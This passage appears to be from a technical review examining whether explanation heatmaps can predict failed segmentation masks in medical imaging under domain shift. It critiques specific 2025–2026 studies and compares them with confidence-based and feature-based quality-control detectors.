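None of these four studies tested whether an explanation could have predicted a poor mask on images from a new source. Many applied papers only present examples. *Explainable and Robust Deep Learning for Liver Segmentation Through U-Net Network*, for instance, shows one image where the heatmap highlights the edge of the liver and the mask is too large, and another where it highlights the liver itself and the mask is accurate. The heatmaps would look the same if they merely followed the masks.

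To be a useful warning of a bad mask, an explanation has to work without the true mask. It should separate good masks from bad ones on images from a new hospital or camera better than the network's confidence or the disagreement between several networks does. No segmentation study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested an explanation this way.

In *XAI-Driven Diagnosis of Generalization Failure in State-Space Cerebrovascular Segmentation Models*, Abuzeid, El-Bana and Al-Kabbany (2025) trained U-Mamba, a recent type of network, to outline blood vessels in CT scans of the head. Its Dice score was 0.86 on the dataset it had trained on and 0.29 on another, which had thinner slices and 3.4 times as much background noise. On the new scans, the Seg-XRes-CAM explanation maps had an IoU of 0.10 with the true vessels and 0.28 with the network's predicted masks. Abuzeid and colleagues conclude that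 the network had learned misleading cues.

The figures do not establish this. A Dice score of 0.29 corresponds to an IoU of about 0.17, so the masks hardly overlapped with the true vessels. A map that partly follows such a mask will miss the vessels too, whatever caused the error. The labels also differ between the collections, and those in the new one focus on the circle of Willis, a ring of arteries at the base of the brain. If the network correctly marked vessels elsewhere, the Dice score would count them as errors, and heat on them would look like reliance on the wrong evidence. The comparison with the true vessels also requires the true masks, so it can help to diagnose a failure but not to predict one.

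*Dissecting Model Failures in Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Segmentation through Explainability-Driven Analysis* (Sakib, Roby and colleagues, 2026) studies a model based on Segment Anything that outlines a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery. It reports that segmentation error correlates strongly and positively with how far the encoder's heatmap differs from the model's probability map. This measure could work without true masks. The result is promising, but it comes from difficult cases that the researchers had selected, not from a new hospital.

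Sakib, Roby and colleagues then trained the model to reduce the mismatch. This could make the mismatch less useful as a warning, because the model might learn to produce matching heatmaps even when its masks are wrong. They also added penalties for implausible changes between neighbouring slices and for poor edges, so the better masks they report cannot be attributed to the heatmap penalty alone.

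Other work uses a model's internals to repair known failures. *Med-SegLens* (2026) amplifies the most active internal feature of a SegFormer on brain tumour scans where the mask was poor. The mean Dice score rose from 0.25 to 0.43 for adults, from 0.59 to 0.62 for children, and from 0.59 to 0.64 for patients from sub-Saharan Africa. Discarding uncertain pixels raised the score slightly for adults but lowered it for the other two groups. These averages cover only failed cases, so a hospital would still need a way to recognise them before applying the repair.

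*SegX* (2025) scores how well a classifier's heatmap matches the clinically important part of an image. The score was generally higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones, but the difference was marginal for SHAP explanations of skin images.

Researchers who try to detect bad masks mostly don't use heatmaps. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025), in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, warn that even advanced networks can outline lung tumours wrongly but confidently on unfamiliar scans. Their detector uses the network's internal features directly. Weng, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *SEG4SEG*, adapt search methods to find groups of images on which a network performs systematically badly. In tests covering four planted types of failure and two real ones, these methods found such groups without needing them labelled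 first.

*Quality Control for Medical Image Segmentation Under Domain Shift with Heteroscedastic Regression* (2026) describes a method that estimates a mask's quality and how certain that estimate is. The method rejected poor masks more reliably than one based on score agreement, and kept many more good masks than methods based on entropy or anomaly detection. A heatmap-based warning would have to be compared with detectors like this one on the same scans from outside the training domain.
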